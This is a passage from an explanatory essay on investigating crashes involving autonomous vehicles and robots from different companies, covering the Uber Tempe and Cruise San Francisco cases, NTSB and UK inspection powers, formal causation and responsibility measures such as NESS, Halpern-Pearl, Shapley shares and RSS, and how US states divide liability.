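|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle; the car was doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
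| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as unknown again, now partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her; held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Started to slow the car gradually and sounded an alert |
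| 0.02 | Switched off when the supervisor took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the system changed the woman's classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber included the one-second pause deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not if it could only make it less severe.

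Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but this switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. After the fatal crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which command takes priority. Both systems could then run at the same time.

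The NTSB checked that Volvo's and Uber's records of the car's movement matched. Volvo's modules had saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data, most of which Uber's system had also recorded. Volvo's data also showed that a seat belt had tightened 1.7 seconds after the impact, and investigators worked out from the timing that the car's second contact with the woman had triggered the belt. The supervisor said she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and a video service's records showed that her account was streaming a television programme.

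Even within one company's data, a slight communication delay meant that investigators couldn't tell whether the car had begun its gradual slowdown before the supervisor took control. This made little difference in Tempe, but a similar delay in the running example could hide which machine moved first.

Both companies ran replays. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. This is useful evidence, but Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians, when the simulated braking began 1.4 seconds before impact.

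Uber's replay used software from September 2018, six months after the crash. In the replay, the software detected the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. This result is encouraging for the new version, but Uber's engineers had rewritten the software with this crash in mind.

The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them had removed a layer of safety. It left Volvo's result of 17 out of 20 out of its formal findings, which seems right given the assumptions behind that result.

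### San Francisco, 2023: what Cruise showed regulators

Regulators had trouble establishing even the basic sequence of events in the Cruise crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024).

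The crash resembles the running example in that one vehicle's behaviour created an emergency for another, but a person was driving the first car, so this was not joint harm by two autonomous machines. The injuries happened in two stages, and a replay in which the robotaxi stayed where it had stopped could have helped to separate them.

Cruise's staff met the mayor's office, NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and other officials the next day. By then more than 100 employees, including some at the meetings, knew about the dragging, according to Cruise's summary of an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". They did not point out the dragging, because they assumed officials would ask about it.

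Cruise and the DMV disagree about what the officials saw. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the accident and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the law firm's report. Cruise's staff said they had played the whole clip. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the law firm's finding that problems with the video connection had impeded or prevented regulators from seeing the car pull over, so both accounts may be honest. The law firm also found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless licence on 24 October.

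Even in the version most favourable to Cruise, regulators would have learned the most important fact, that the car dragged the woman, only if they had noticed it in a video played over a poor connection. Fortune reported that some of Cruise's early communications mentioned the car stopping after it hit her, but not the dragging. Those statements were true but incomplete. An investigator with the robotaxi's log would have seen from the car's speed and position alone that it moved again.

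The law firm's inquiry also had limits. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Its report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

Cruise also ran a simulation and told California's utilities regulator that one of its cars, in the human driver's place, would have detected and avoided the pedestrian. That may be true, but the simulation replaced the human driver and left out Cruise's own part in the injury. A company that runs its own simulation can choose which vehicle to change.

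### Who should lead the investigation

In most minor crashes, the public gets only the company's account. After a cyclist collided with a Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco in April 2025, Zoox wrote the official report and gave regulators video that it declined to publish, according to GovTech's *Takeaways From Robotaxi and E-Bike Accident in San Francisco*. In July 2026, a car in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into the front of a Waymo. Waymo's report to NHTSA, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, describes its car as stationary, which is probably correct, but Waymo holds the best evidence of that.

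An independent investigator can collect such evidence directly. In the US, the NTSB does this with help from the companies, which it makes "parties" to the investigation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) limits this status to organisations whose staff, activities or products were involved and that can supply technical experts. A party's representative can't be a lawyer for the company or represent insurers or claimants. The NTSB alone decides how to extract and test data. It can also issue subpoenas and remove a party that withholds information. The rules, as published on FindLaw, also require parties to promptly hand over what they obtain.

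Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transport department were all parties to the Tempe investigation. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that parties check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis. They can propose their own findings, which go into the public file.

Britain is setting up a different system. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates government inspectors who can require any person to hand over information and can forbid anyone to alter evidence. Intentionally obstructing them, or knowingly giving them false information, is punishable by up to two years in prison. They can enter and search premises, usually with a warrant, and can require the police to let them interview a witness first.

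These powers suit joint harm well. An inspector can investigate any road incident, even one without a collision, that arises from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and causes or could have caused damage. In the running example, the accident would fall within the Act if Company B's robotaxi was authorised. The inspector could then demand records from Company A too, even if the law didn't treat its delivery robot as an automated vehicle.

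The British government's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, lists collisions between two automated vehicles and near misses among the incidents that inspectors could examine. It also proposes barring the regulator that penalises companies from obtaining evidence from the inspectors. The Act leaves it to later regulations whether companies can comment on draft reports and whether outside experts can join an investigation, so Britain could still adopt something like the party system. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

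Neither system determines who should pay. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its final reports in civil claims for damages, although the investigators' factual reports can be used. A British inspector's report may contain findings that suggest someone was at fault, but not an opinion on whether they were, and regulations will determine whether courts can use the report. The cyclist may therefore be able to use the facts that investigators uncover, but not their conclusions.

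### Whether companies should take part

The best argument for letting companies take part in an investigation is that investigators need their engineers. A private log may contain fields that only the vendor can explain. The NTSB has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents a year, most of them in aviation, so it can't keep specialists in every company's software. Participation can also make roads safer sooner. Investigators and Uber discussed problems during the Tempe inquiry, and Uber had changed its software and procedures nearly a year before the final report.

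The main argument against giving the companies party status is that they may owe a lot of money if the facts show they were at fault. They choose which engineers to send, and they know which questions would be embarrassing. Party status also gives them early access to evidence, while the injured person has no representative in the investigation. The cyclist in the running example would have nobody to challenge Company B's explanation of a gap in its log.

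When machines from two companies jointly cause harm, the companies' opposing interests provide a partial check on their records. If Company B uses the wrong clock correction, Company A's engineers have good reason to look for the error and know enough to prove it. Federal regulations make such checks possible by letting the NTSB share one party's confidential information with another. That sharing may also make competitors more reluctant to volunteer information beyond what the rules require.

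Rival companies can still share an interest. If their machines were involved in a collision with a cyclist, for example, both companies would gain from a finding that the cyclist had been riding too fast, and neither would have a reason to question weak evidence for it. An independent investigator therefore has to look harder at the points on which the companies agree.

The NTSB's rule that companies may help with the facts but not the analysis is a sensible compromise, but it is harder to apply when a crash is replayed in simulation. The results depend on decisions about how well the sensors worked, how the pedestrian moved and which vehicle to change, even though they look like facts. Companies should probably supply the software and the engineers to run it, while the investigators make those decisions and let the other company's engineers watch.

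## Tests for deciding which machine caused the harm

Both companies can accept the investigators' timeline and still disagree about which machine caused the cyclist's injury, because "cause" has several definitions. The simplest and most familiar in law is the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it.

In the running example, the counterfactual replays showed that both machines meet this test. But so do many things that nobody would blame, such as the cyclist's decision to go out that day.

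The test fails in the other direction if the facts change. Suppose the robot is heavier and backs straight into the cyclist, and at the same instant the robotaxi drifts out of its lane and hits the cyclist from the other side. Either impact alone would have caused the same $1,000,000 injury. Each company can truthfully argue that the cyclist would have suffered the same injury without its machine. Neither machine is a but-for cause, so under this test nobody caused the injury. Below, "both-needed" refers to the original accident and "either-enough" to this one.

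### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Legal scholars repaired the test by looking at sets of conditions. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, which takes two steps to check:

1. Find a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm.
2. Take the act out of the set. If what remains is no longer enough, the act was a cause.

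In the either-enough case, the robotaxi's drift and the cyclist's position form a sufficient set without the robot. The cyclist's position alone is not enough, so the robotaxi is a cause. By the same reasoning, the robot is also a cause. In the both-needed case, every sufficient set includes both machines' behaviour, so both are causes again. Porter and colleagues use NESS as their test of causal responsibility because it works across the whole range of cases.

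The test's weak point is the word "sufficient". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) discusses an example from Richard Wright, the legal scholar who developed the test in most detail. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots and kills her before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answers that the set of conditions must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial, but objects that the poisoned tea is just as sufficient without it, since Pamela dies either way.

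Machines could easily produce the same puzzle. If the robot knocks the cyclist down a moment before the robotaxi would have, the robotaxi is in Claire's position.

### Actual cause in words and symbols

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, avoid the problem by requiring an explicit model first. For the two machines, the model needs three variables:

- R is 1 if the robot behaves as it did, and 0 if it stays on the kerb.
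- T is 1 if the robotaxi behaves as it did, and 0 if it drives slowly enough to stop.
- H is 1 if the cyclist is hurt, and 0 if not.

An equation then gives the outcome for every combination. It is H = min(R, T) when the harm requires both R and T, and H = max(R, T) when either is enough.

Halpern and Pearl revised their definition several times. The simplest version comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Let M be the model, u the background facts and φ the harm. The symbol ⊨ means that a statement is true in the model, and ← means setting a variable by hand. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

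1. (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The act and the harm both happened.
2. There is another value x′, and a set of other variables W with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If the act had been different while the variables in W stayed as they really were, the harm would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. This keeps out irrelevant extras, such as the robot reversing *and* flashing its lights.

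In the both-needed case, setting R to 0 gives H = min(0, 1) = 0, so the robot's behaviour is a cause. The robotaxi's behaviour is a cause for the same reason. W can be left empty, which is why every but-for cause also counts as an actual cause.

In the either-enough case, setting R to 0 gives H = max(0, 1) = 1, and the cyclist is still hurt. Only changing both variables brings H to 0, so the pair is the cause and each machine is "part of a cause". Earlier versions of the definition let the analyst imagine T = 0 while testing R, which makes each machine a cause in its own right. Halpern gives "part of a cause" much the same role as "cause" had in those versions, so the difference matters little here.

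W matters when one machine reaches the cyclist first. The model then needs two more variables, one for the robot hitting the cyclist and one for the robotaxi hitting the cyclist, which can happen only if the robot hasn't already done so. The robotaxi never actually made contact. If that fact is held fixed and the robot's reversal is removed, the cyclist is unhurt, so the robot is a cause. The robotaxi is not, because the robot hits the cyclist whatever the robotaxi does. This is the right answer, but it depends on knowing which machine was first. If they arrived a tenth of a second apart, an uncorrected clock error of 0.2 seconds could reverse their recorded order and make the wrong company's machine appear to be the cause.

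The answer also depends on the model, and Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that two closely related models can lead to opposite conclusions about the same act. For instance, a model without the two extra variables can't distinguish an accident in which the robot hit first from one in which both machines hit together. There are also rival definitions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl family by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of papers that try to improve on it. This matters less for the original accident, because Halpern proved that all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count but-for causes as causes.

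### Degree of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, but people often want to know how much each party contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that act decisive. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k = 0 and each vote scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

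When both machines were needed to cause the harm, each was already decisive, so k = 0 and the robot and the robotaxi each score 1. When either machine alone was enough, the robot becomes decisive only after one other change, removing the robotaxi's impact. The same applies to the robotaxi with the roles reversed, so k = 1 and each machine scores 1/2.

These scores can't be used to divide the damages between the companies. They add up to 2 in the first case, and it would be odd to halve a company's responsibility because a second machine was also dangerous enough to cause the injury alone. Chockler and Halpern note that this conflicts with US tort law, where a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer was also a cause. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score.

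Chockler reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later research suggesting that people also consider how many different ways an act could have become decisive.

Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" also accounts for what each party knew. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that marksman has responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has blame 1/10.

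Blame and responsibility can differ widely, as they do under the odds assumed earlier for the robot and robotaxi. If one robotaxi in ten swerves dangerously when a robot reverses, Company A's blame for the reversal is 0.1. If a robot reverses once in 10,000 crossings, Company B's blame for driving in a way that makes a reversal dangerous is 0.0001. Both machines still have responsibility 1. Company B's blame could be higher, though, because a court may consider what the company should have known. If proper testing would have shown that robots stopped at a kerb reverse one time in 20, Company B's blame rises to 0.05.

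### Shapley shares

A measure that divides the total loss between the machines must account for overlap in their effects. If both machines were needed to cause the harm, removing either one prevents the whole $1,000,000 loss, so their separate effects add up to $2,000,000. If either machine alone was enough, removing just one prevents none of the loss, so their separate effects add up to $0.

The Shapley value, from game theory, solves this by adding the parties one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributes. Write v(S) for the harm that occurs when the machines in group S behave as they did and the rest behave properly. With n machines, machine i's share is the sum, over every group S that leaves it out, of

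|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

For two machines, this is half of what a machine contributes when added first plus half of what it contributes when added second. Counting the whole injury as 1, Company A's robot gets:

- **Both needed:** ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- **Either enough:** ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The robotaxi gets the same, so each company's share is $500,000 in both cases.

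| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| **But-for test** | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
| **NESS test** | Both are causes | Both are causes |
| **Halpern's 2015 definition** | Each is a cause | Each is part of a cause |
| **Degree of responsibility** | 1 each | ½ each |
| **Shapley share** | ½ each | ½ each |

The even split comes almost entirely from symmetry, although it looks like a finding. The calculation's only input was that both machines mattered in the same way, so it gave them equal shares. It would produce the same split if Company B's car had been speeding and the robot had made a small, understandable error. Juries, which often set percentages in US cases, can take such differences into account.

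The split also depends on how the analyst counts acts. According to the replays, the robotaxi's fast approach and its swerve were each necessary to the injury. If the analyst counts them separately, there are three necessary acts, each with a third of the liability. Company B would then owe $666,667 and Company A $333,333 for the same accident. Counting by company restores the even split, but that looks less fair if one company made five mistakes and the other made one.

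### Measures applied to interacting agents

Researchers have begun to apply these measures to systems of several agents, with more realistic inputs than a yes or no. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two autonomous vehicles approaching a snowy junction without signals. If they brake, the first has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second has a 0.6 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash.

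To find each vehicle's share, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash for each group, assuming that any vehicle outside the group does its best to prevent one:

- Neither brakes: 1
- Only the second brakes: 0.6
- Only the first brakes: 0.2
- Both brake: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The first vehicle's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second's is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because neither includes the 0.12 chance of a crash whatever the vehicles did. If the companies had to divide the whole $1,000,000 in the same ratio, they would pay about $727,000 and $273,000.

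The vehicle that was better able to stop bears the larger share, since its failure to brake lost a better chance of preventing the crash. This is partly right, but it gives makers an incentive to fit worse tyres. If the second vehicle's tyres had been as good as the first's, the same formula would give each vehicle 0.48, doubling the second vehicle's share for the same failure to brake. A court would probably want to count poor tyres as a fault in themselves.

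The measures diverge further with more than two agents. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) describes a case with three players in which the first and third together, or the second and third together, could have brought about the outcome. An adapted degree of responsibility gives all three players 1/2, even though the third belongs to both pairs. Shapley shares are 2/3 for the third player and 1/6 for each of the others, which seems much more sensible.

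Real machines also make many decisions in sequence. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends Chockler and Halpern's measure to agents acting over time and accounts for how large a part each agent plays in a cause. This is one way to assess the responsibility of a robotaxi that first approaches too fast and then swerves.

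A Shapley calculation needs a separate replay for every possible group of machines, so two machines need four replays and 20 need more than a million. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the behaviour of groups of agents, reduces the number of replays by sampling groups at random. That would be workable for a warehouse pile-up if the vendors supplied software that could run the replays.

All of this work uses invented or simulated cases in which the probabilities are known. After a real crash, the companies would dispute probabilities like the 0.2 and the 0.6.

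### Fault by rule

Another approach is to set driving rules in advance and blame whichever vehicle breaks them. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents RSS as a mathematical version of the duty of care in negligence law. Its common-sense rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and avoiding an accident when possible without causing another.

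The rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum distance:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

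Suppose Company B's robotaxi follows Company C's, both at 10 metres per second. Take ρ as 0.5 seconds, a as 2, b as 5 and B as 8 metres per second squared. The minimum safe gap is then d = 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 metres. If the gap falls below that, Company B's car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again. If it doesn't, and hits the car in front, it is responsible. Company C's car breaks the rule if it brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared.

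Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every vehicle follows the rules and the assumptions behind them hold. This rules out an accident in which nobody is at fault only if everyone uses the same numbers. Suppose Company C set B at 9 for its own cars. One of them brakes at 9 and stops in 5.6 metres. Company B's car, 11.2 metres behind and accelerating at 2 when the braking begins, responds as its own settings require and still hits Company C's car at about 2.4 metres per second (5 mph). Each company can show that its car obeyed the rule as that company had programmed it.

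Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the numbers. The choice involves a trade-off, since a very high B would make every car treat the one ahead as if it could stop instantly, and traffic would barely move. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is a social judgement. It also finds ambiguities in the rules, which Mobileye wrote as equations of motion rather than in formal logic.

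RSS is less protective when only one machine follows it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that a car's safety proof holds only while other vehicles stay within a set range of behaviour. If they go outside that range, a car that follows the rules may still crash, even if it avoids blame.

In the running example, suppose Company B built its robotaxi to follow RSS and Company A did not know about RSS. The robotaxi was 9 metres away when the robot's wheels dropped into the road. With the numbers above, the robotaxi needed 5 + 0.25 + 12.1, or about 17.4 metres, to stop for a stationary object. Under RSS, a car with priority may assume that a pedestrian waiting on the pavement will stay there, and it is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too close for it to stop. If the same applies to robots, Company B would not have been responsible for hitting the robot.

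But the robotaxi hit the cyclist. Under RSS, swerving is a proper response only if it respects the safe distances to everyone else, so Company B's robotaxi broke the rules. The robot broke them too, by entering the road when it did. However, RSS compares vehicles two at a time, and the robot was never dangerously close to the cyclist. The method therefore appears to assign all responsibility for the injury to Company B, even though the robot created the emergency.

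RSS also doesn't specify what share each side should pay when two vehicles both break a rule. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which checks parts of RSS by formal proof, describes responsibility as shared when cars drive towards each other in one lane. Both have to brake, and if neither does, both are at fault.

### IEEE 2846

Models like RSS rely on assumptions about how other road users will behave. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses which behaviour an automated vehicle's designers should treat as reasonably foreseeable. It could help establish whether Company B was entitled to assume that a robot at the kerb would keep going.

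According to *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024), the standard provides only a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users move and leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine them. Researchers have started to work out numerical values for these assumptions. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits on road users' motion from recorded traffic in four scenarios, but leaves junctions and hidden road users for later work.

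The standard also leaves out what other road users may expect from the automated vehicle. As *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out, it covers only what they may do around it. When two automated machines meet, each is a road user to the other, so both kinds of expectation matter.

### The choice of baseline

All the tests compare what a machine did with what it should have done, and critics object that whoever chooses this baseline largely determines which machine is found to have caused the harm.

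In the running example, a change of about 1 mph in the speed that counts as proper driving can change Company A's share by $500,000. The robotaxi approached at 10 metres per second and had 14 metres to stop. If the proper speed was 9 metres per second (20 mph), it would have stopped in 13.5 metres, given the reaction time and braking assumed in the replays. Both machines were then necessary to the injury, and the Shapley shares are half each. If the proper speed was 9.5 metres per second (21 mph), the robotaxi would have needed 14.7 metres. Assuming that it would still have swerved, its extra speed made no difference, and Company A's share rises to the full $1,000,000.

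The robot's baseline matters just as much. If the robot was right to back away from a child, its behaviour already matches the baseline. If the robotaxi's proper speed is taken as 9 metres per second, Company B then bears the whole share.

Halpern discusses an example from Wright that raises the same problem without machines. One defendant releases 15 units of effluent and another releases 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The second defendant's 13 units made no difference if the first could only have released all 15 or none, but they become a cause if the first could have released just 4.

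Mu and Najib compare each vehicle with the best it could have done, to avoid choosing a standard of care. This test is stricter than negligence law, which requires only reasonable care. It also still requires a choice about which actions count as available. If staying in the depot counts, every robotaxi could have prevented every accident it was in.

Halpern admits that letting analysts decide what counts as normal may give them too much freedom, but says the law already supplies many of the norms. Legislation sets standards for seat belts, contracts set terms, and negligence law uses the "reasonable person" standard. He also sees an advantage in having a formal model, because people must then argue openly about which description of the world is better.

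In one of Halpern's legal examples, which closely resembles the running example, a pedestrian lawfully crossing a street jumps out of the way of an oncoming car and injures a bystander. The pedestrian isn't liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too. Company B would no doubt compare its robotaxi's swerve to that jump, but the comparison is weak because the pedestrian was in danger, while the robotaxi, judging by the replays, swerved mainly to protect a delivery robot.

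The law's norms are much less developed for delivery robots than for drivers, so the objection still partly holds. But investigators can still use the calculations by repeating them over a range of baselines. If the robot should have stayed on the kerb, the calculations give the same even split for every proper approach speed up to about 9.2 metres per second, and assign the whole share to Company A for every speed between that and the car's actual speed. The companies would then need to argue only about whether a careful robotaxi would have passed that robot at more than 9.2 metres per second.

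## How courts divide liability among several companies

A US jury could assign Company A 30% of the responsibility for the cyclist's injury and Company B 70% without using a formal measure such as a Shapley share. How much the cyclist collects depends on state law and on whether both companies can pay. Most of these rules are much older than autonomous machines, and courts have had almost no chance to apply them to cases involving two such machines from different companies.

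### Grounds for a claim

The cyclist needs a legal reason for each company to pay, such as negligence. Software can't be negligent, so the claim has to be about what people at the company did. For example, Company A's engineers may have released a robot that didn't check behind itself before reversing, or Company B's engineers may have chosen too high a speed for passing robots at the kerb.

The other main reason is a product defect. US law recognises manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. Every copy of a program is the same, so most disputes about driving software are likely to concern its design. Florida courts use two tests for a defect, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026):

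- **Consumer expectations:** did the product perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, in its intended use or a reasonably foreseeable one?
- **Risk and utility:** could a reasonable alternative design have reduced the foreseeable risks, and did leaving it out make the product unsafe?

Florida judges a design by what was technically possible when the company made the product.

The first test is hard to apply to delivery robots, because few people have firm expectations about what a robot will do at a kerb. The counterfactual replays are well suited to the second test. A simulation in which the robotaxi approaches at 7 metres per second and stops in time is evidence that a safer design existed, though Company B could reply that a fleet driving that slowly would block traffic.

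Strict product liability generally applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products. Company A builds and runs its own robots, so it could argue that it has never sold one and that the cyclist must therefore prove negligence. If a vendor had sold the robot to Company A, the cyclist could usually sue that vendor over a defect, even though the cyclist never bought or used the robot.

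### One injury or two

In the running example, the cyclist falls once and suffers an indivisible injury, meaning one that cannot be split into parts caused by different parties. If the robot had instead broken the cyclist's wrist and the robotaxi had broken a leg a minute later, a court could make each company pay for the injury it caused. The jury's 30% and 70% don't make the injury divisible, because they measure responsibility rather than which company broke which bone.

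It is less clear whether the injuries in the 2023 Cruise crash can be divided, because a human driver hit the pedestrian before the robotaxi ran over and dragged her. Doctors might be able to attribute some injuries to the dragging, but probably not all of them. Many courts require a defendant who wants to split liability for an injury to prove that the injury can be divided, so uncertainty tends to favour the victim.

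### Who bears the missing $700,000

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full damages from any one of the liable parties, while several liability requires each party to pay only its own share.

Suppose the jury assigns 30% of the fault to Company A and 70% to Company B, but Company B is insolvent, with no insurance or assets left.

| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
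|---|---|---|
| **Company A pays** | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| **Company B pays** | $0 | $0 |
| **Cyclist receives** | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| **Who bears Company B's $700,000** | Company A | The cyclist |

If Company B could pay, Company A would end up paying $300,000 and Company B $700,000 under either rule. The choice of rule matters when a company can't pay, or when the victim can't find it or sue it.

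The case for joint and several liability is that the cyclist did nothing wrong, and none of the injury would have happened without Company A's robot. Company A could also have insured against this risk more easily than the cyclist.

Critics of joint and several liability object that a company with a tiny share of the fault can end up paying for nearly everything. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman driving a small car at a Disney attraction was hurt when her fiancé rammed it from behind. The jury assigned 85% of the fault to him, 14% to her and 1% to Disney. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her losses. Florida later replaced joint and several liability with several liability for most negligence claims.

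The objection has some merit for companies whose machines meet by chance, because Company A can check a supplier's finances but not those of every company whose vehicles might pass its robots. Still, the cyclist has even less control over which companies' machines are on the road.

### How states differ

No single rule applies in a majority of US states. To compare the rules, suppose $600,000 of the cyclist's loss is medical costs and lost earnings, and $400,000 is pain and suffering. Company B still has no money to pay. The table gives each state's general rule for negligence, though most states make exceptions.

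| Rule | Example | Company A pays | Cyclist goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | Massachusetts | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several for a party with at least 25% of the fault | Illinois | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | California | $720,000 | $280,000 |
| Joint and several only for a party with more than 50% of the fault | Texas | $300,000 | $700,000 |
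| Several | Arizona, Florida | $300,000 | $700,000 |

In California, Company A owes all of the $600,000 and 30% of the $400,000, which is another $120,000.

The same accident would therefore cost Company A more than three times as much in Chicago as in Austin. Thresholds also make large sums depend on differences in fault that are too small for juries to measure. In Illinois, a company with 24% of the fault still owes all the medical costs but only its own share of everything else, so moving from 25% to 24% could save it several hundred thousand dollars.

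States also differ on whether a jury may assign a share of fault to someone who isn't part of the lawsuit. Florida and Arizona allow it. Suppose the cyclist sues only Company A because Company B is bankrupt. Company A can then blame Company B's robotaxi, and every percentage point of fault it shifts to Company B saves it $10,000. With Company B absent from court, the cyclist has to defend the robotaxi's driving against Company A's engineers, probably without the robotaxi's logs.

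### If the cyclist was also at fault

If the cyclist had been riding without lights, the jury might assign 10% of the fault to the cyclist, 27% to Company A and 63% to Company B. Most states apply comparative fault, which would reduce the award by the cyclist's 10% share, from $1 million to $900,000. In most of these states, a victim recovers nothing if their share reaches 50% or 51%, depending on the state.

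Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar a negligence claim by anyone who was even slightly at fault. Washington, D.C., where Serve and Coco run delivery robots, relaxed that rule in 2016 for pedestrians and cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles. A delivery robot might not count as a motor vehicle, so a slightly careless cyclist hit by a robot might still recover nothing.

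Some states divide an insolvent party's share among everyone else who was at fault, including the victim. Company B's missing $630,000 would then fall on Company A and the cyclist in the ratio 27 to 10:

- Company A's extra share: $630,000 × 27/37 = $459,730
- Cyclist's extra share: $630,000 × 10/37 = $170,270

Company A would pay $270,000 + $459,730 = $729,730. This seems a fair compromise when the victim was careless. If the victim was blameless, Company A bears the entire missing share, as it would under joint and several liability.

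### Contribution and settlements

A company that has paid more than its share can claim the excess from the others who are liable. This claim is called contribution. If Company A has paid the full $1,000,000, it can claim $700,000 from Company B. But if Company B's creditors get 10 cents on the dollar, Company A recovers only $70,000.

Contribution lets the cyclist collect from Company A first, and the two companies can then argue over each company's share. They are much better placed than the cyclist to do that because they have the logs and the engineers. This advantage matters more for autonomous machines than for ordinary cars.

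States differ in how they account for a settlement when calculating what the remaining defendant owes. Suppose Company B is solvent and settles with the cyclist for $400,000 before trial, and the jury later finds that its share of the $1 million in damages was $700,000. Some states subtract the settlement amount from the damages, so Company A owes $600,000. Others subtract Company B's share, so Company A owes $300,000 and the cyclist receives only $700,000 in total, because the settlement was $300,000 less than that share.

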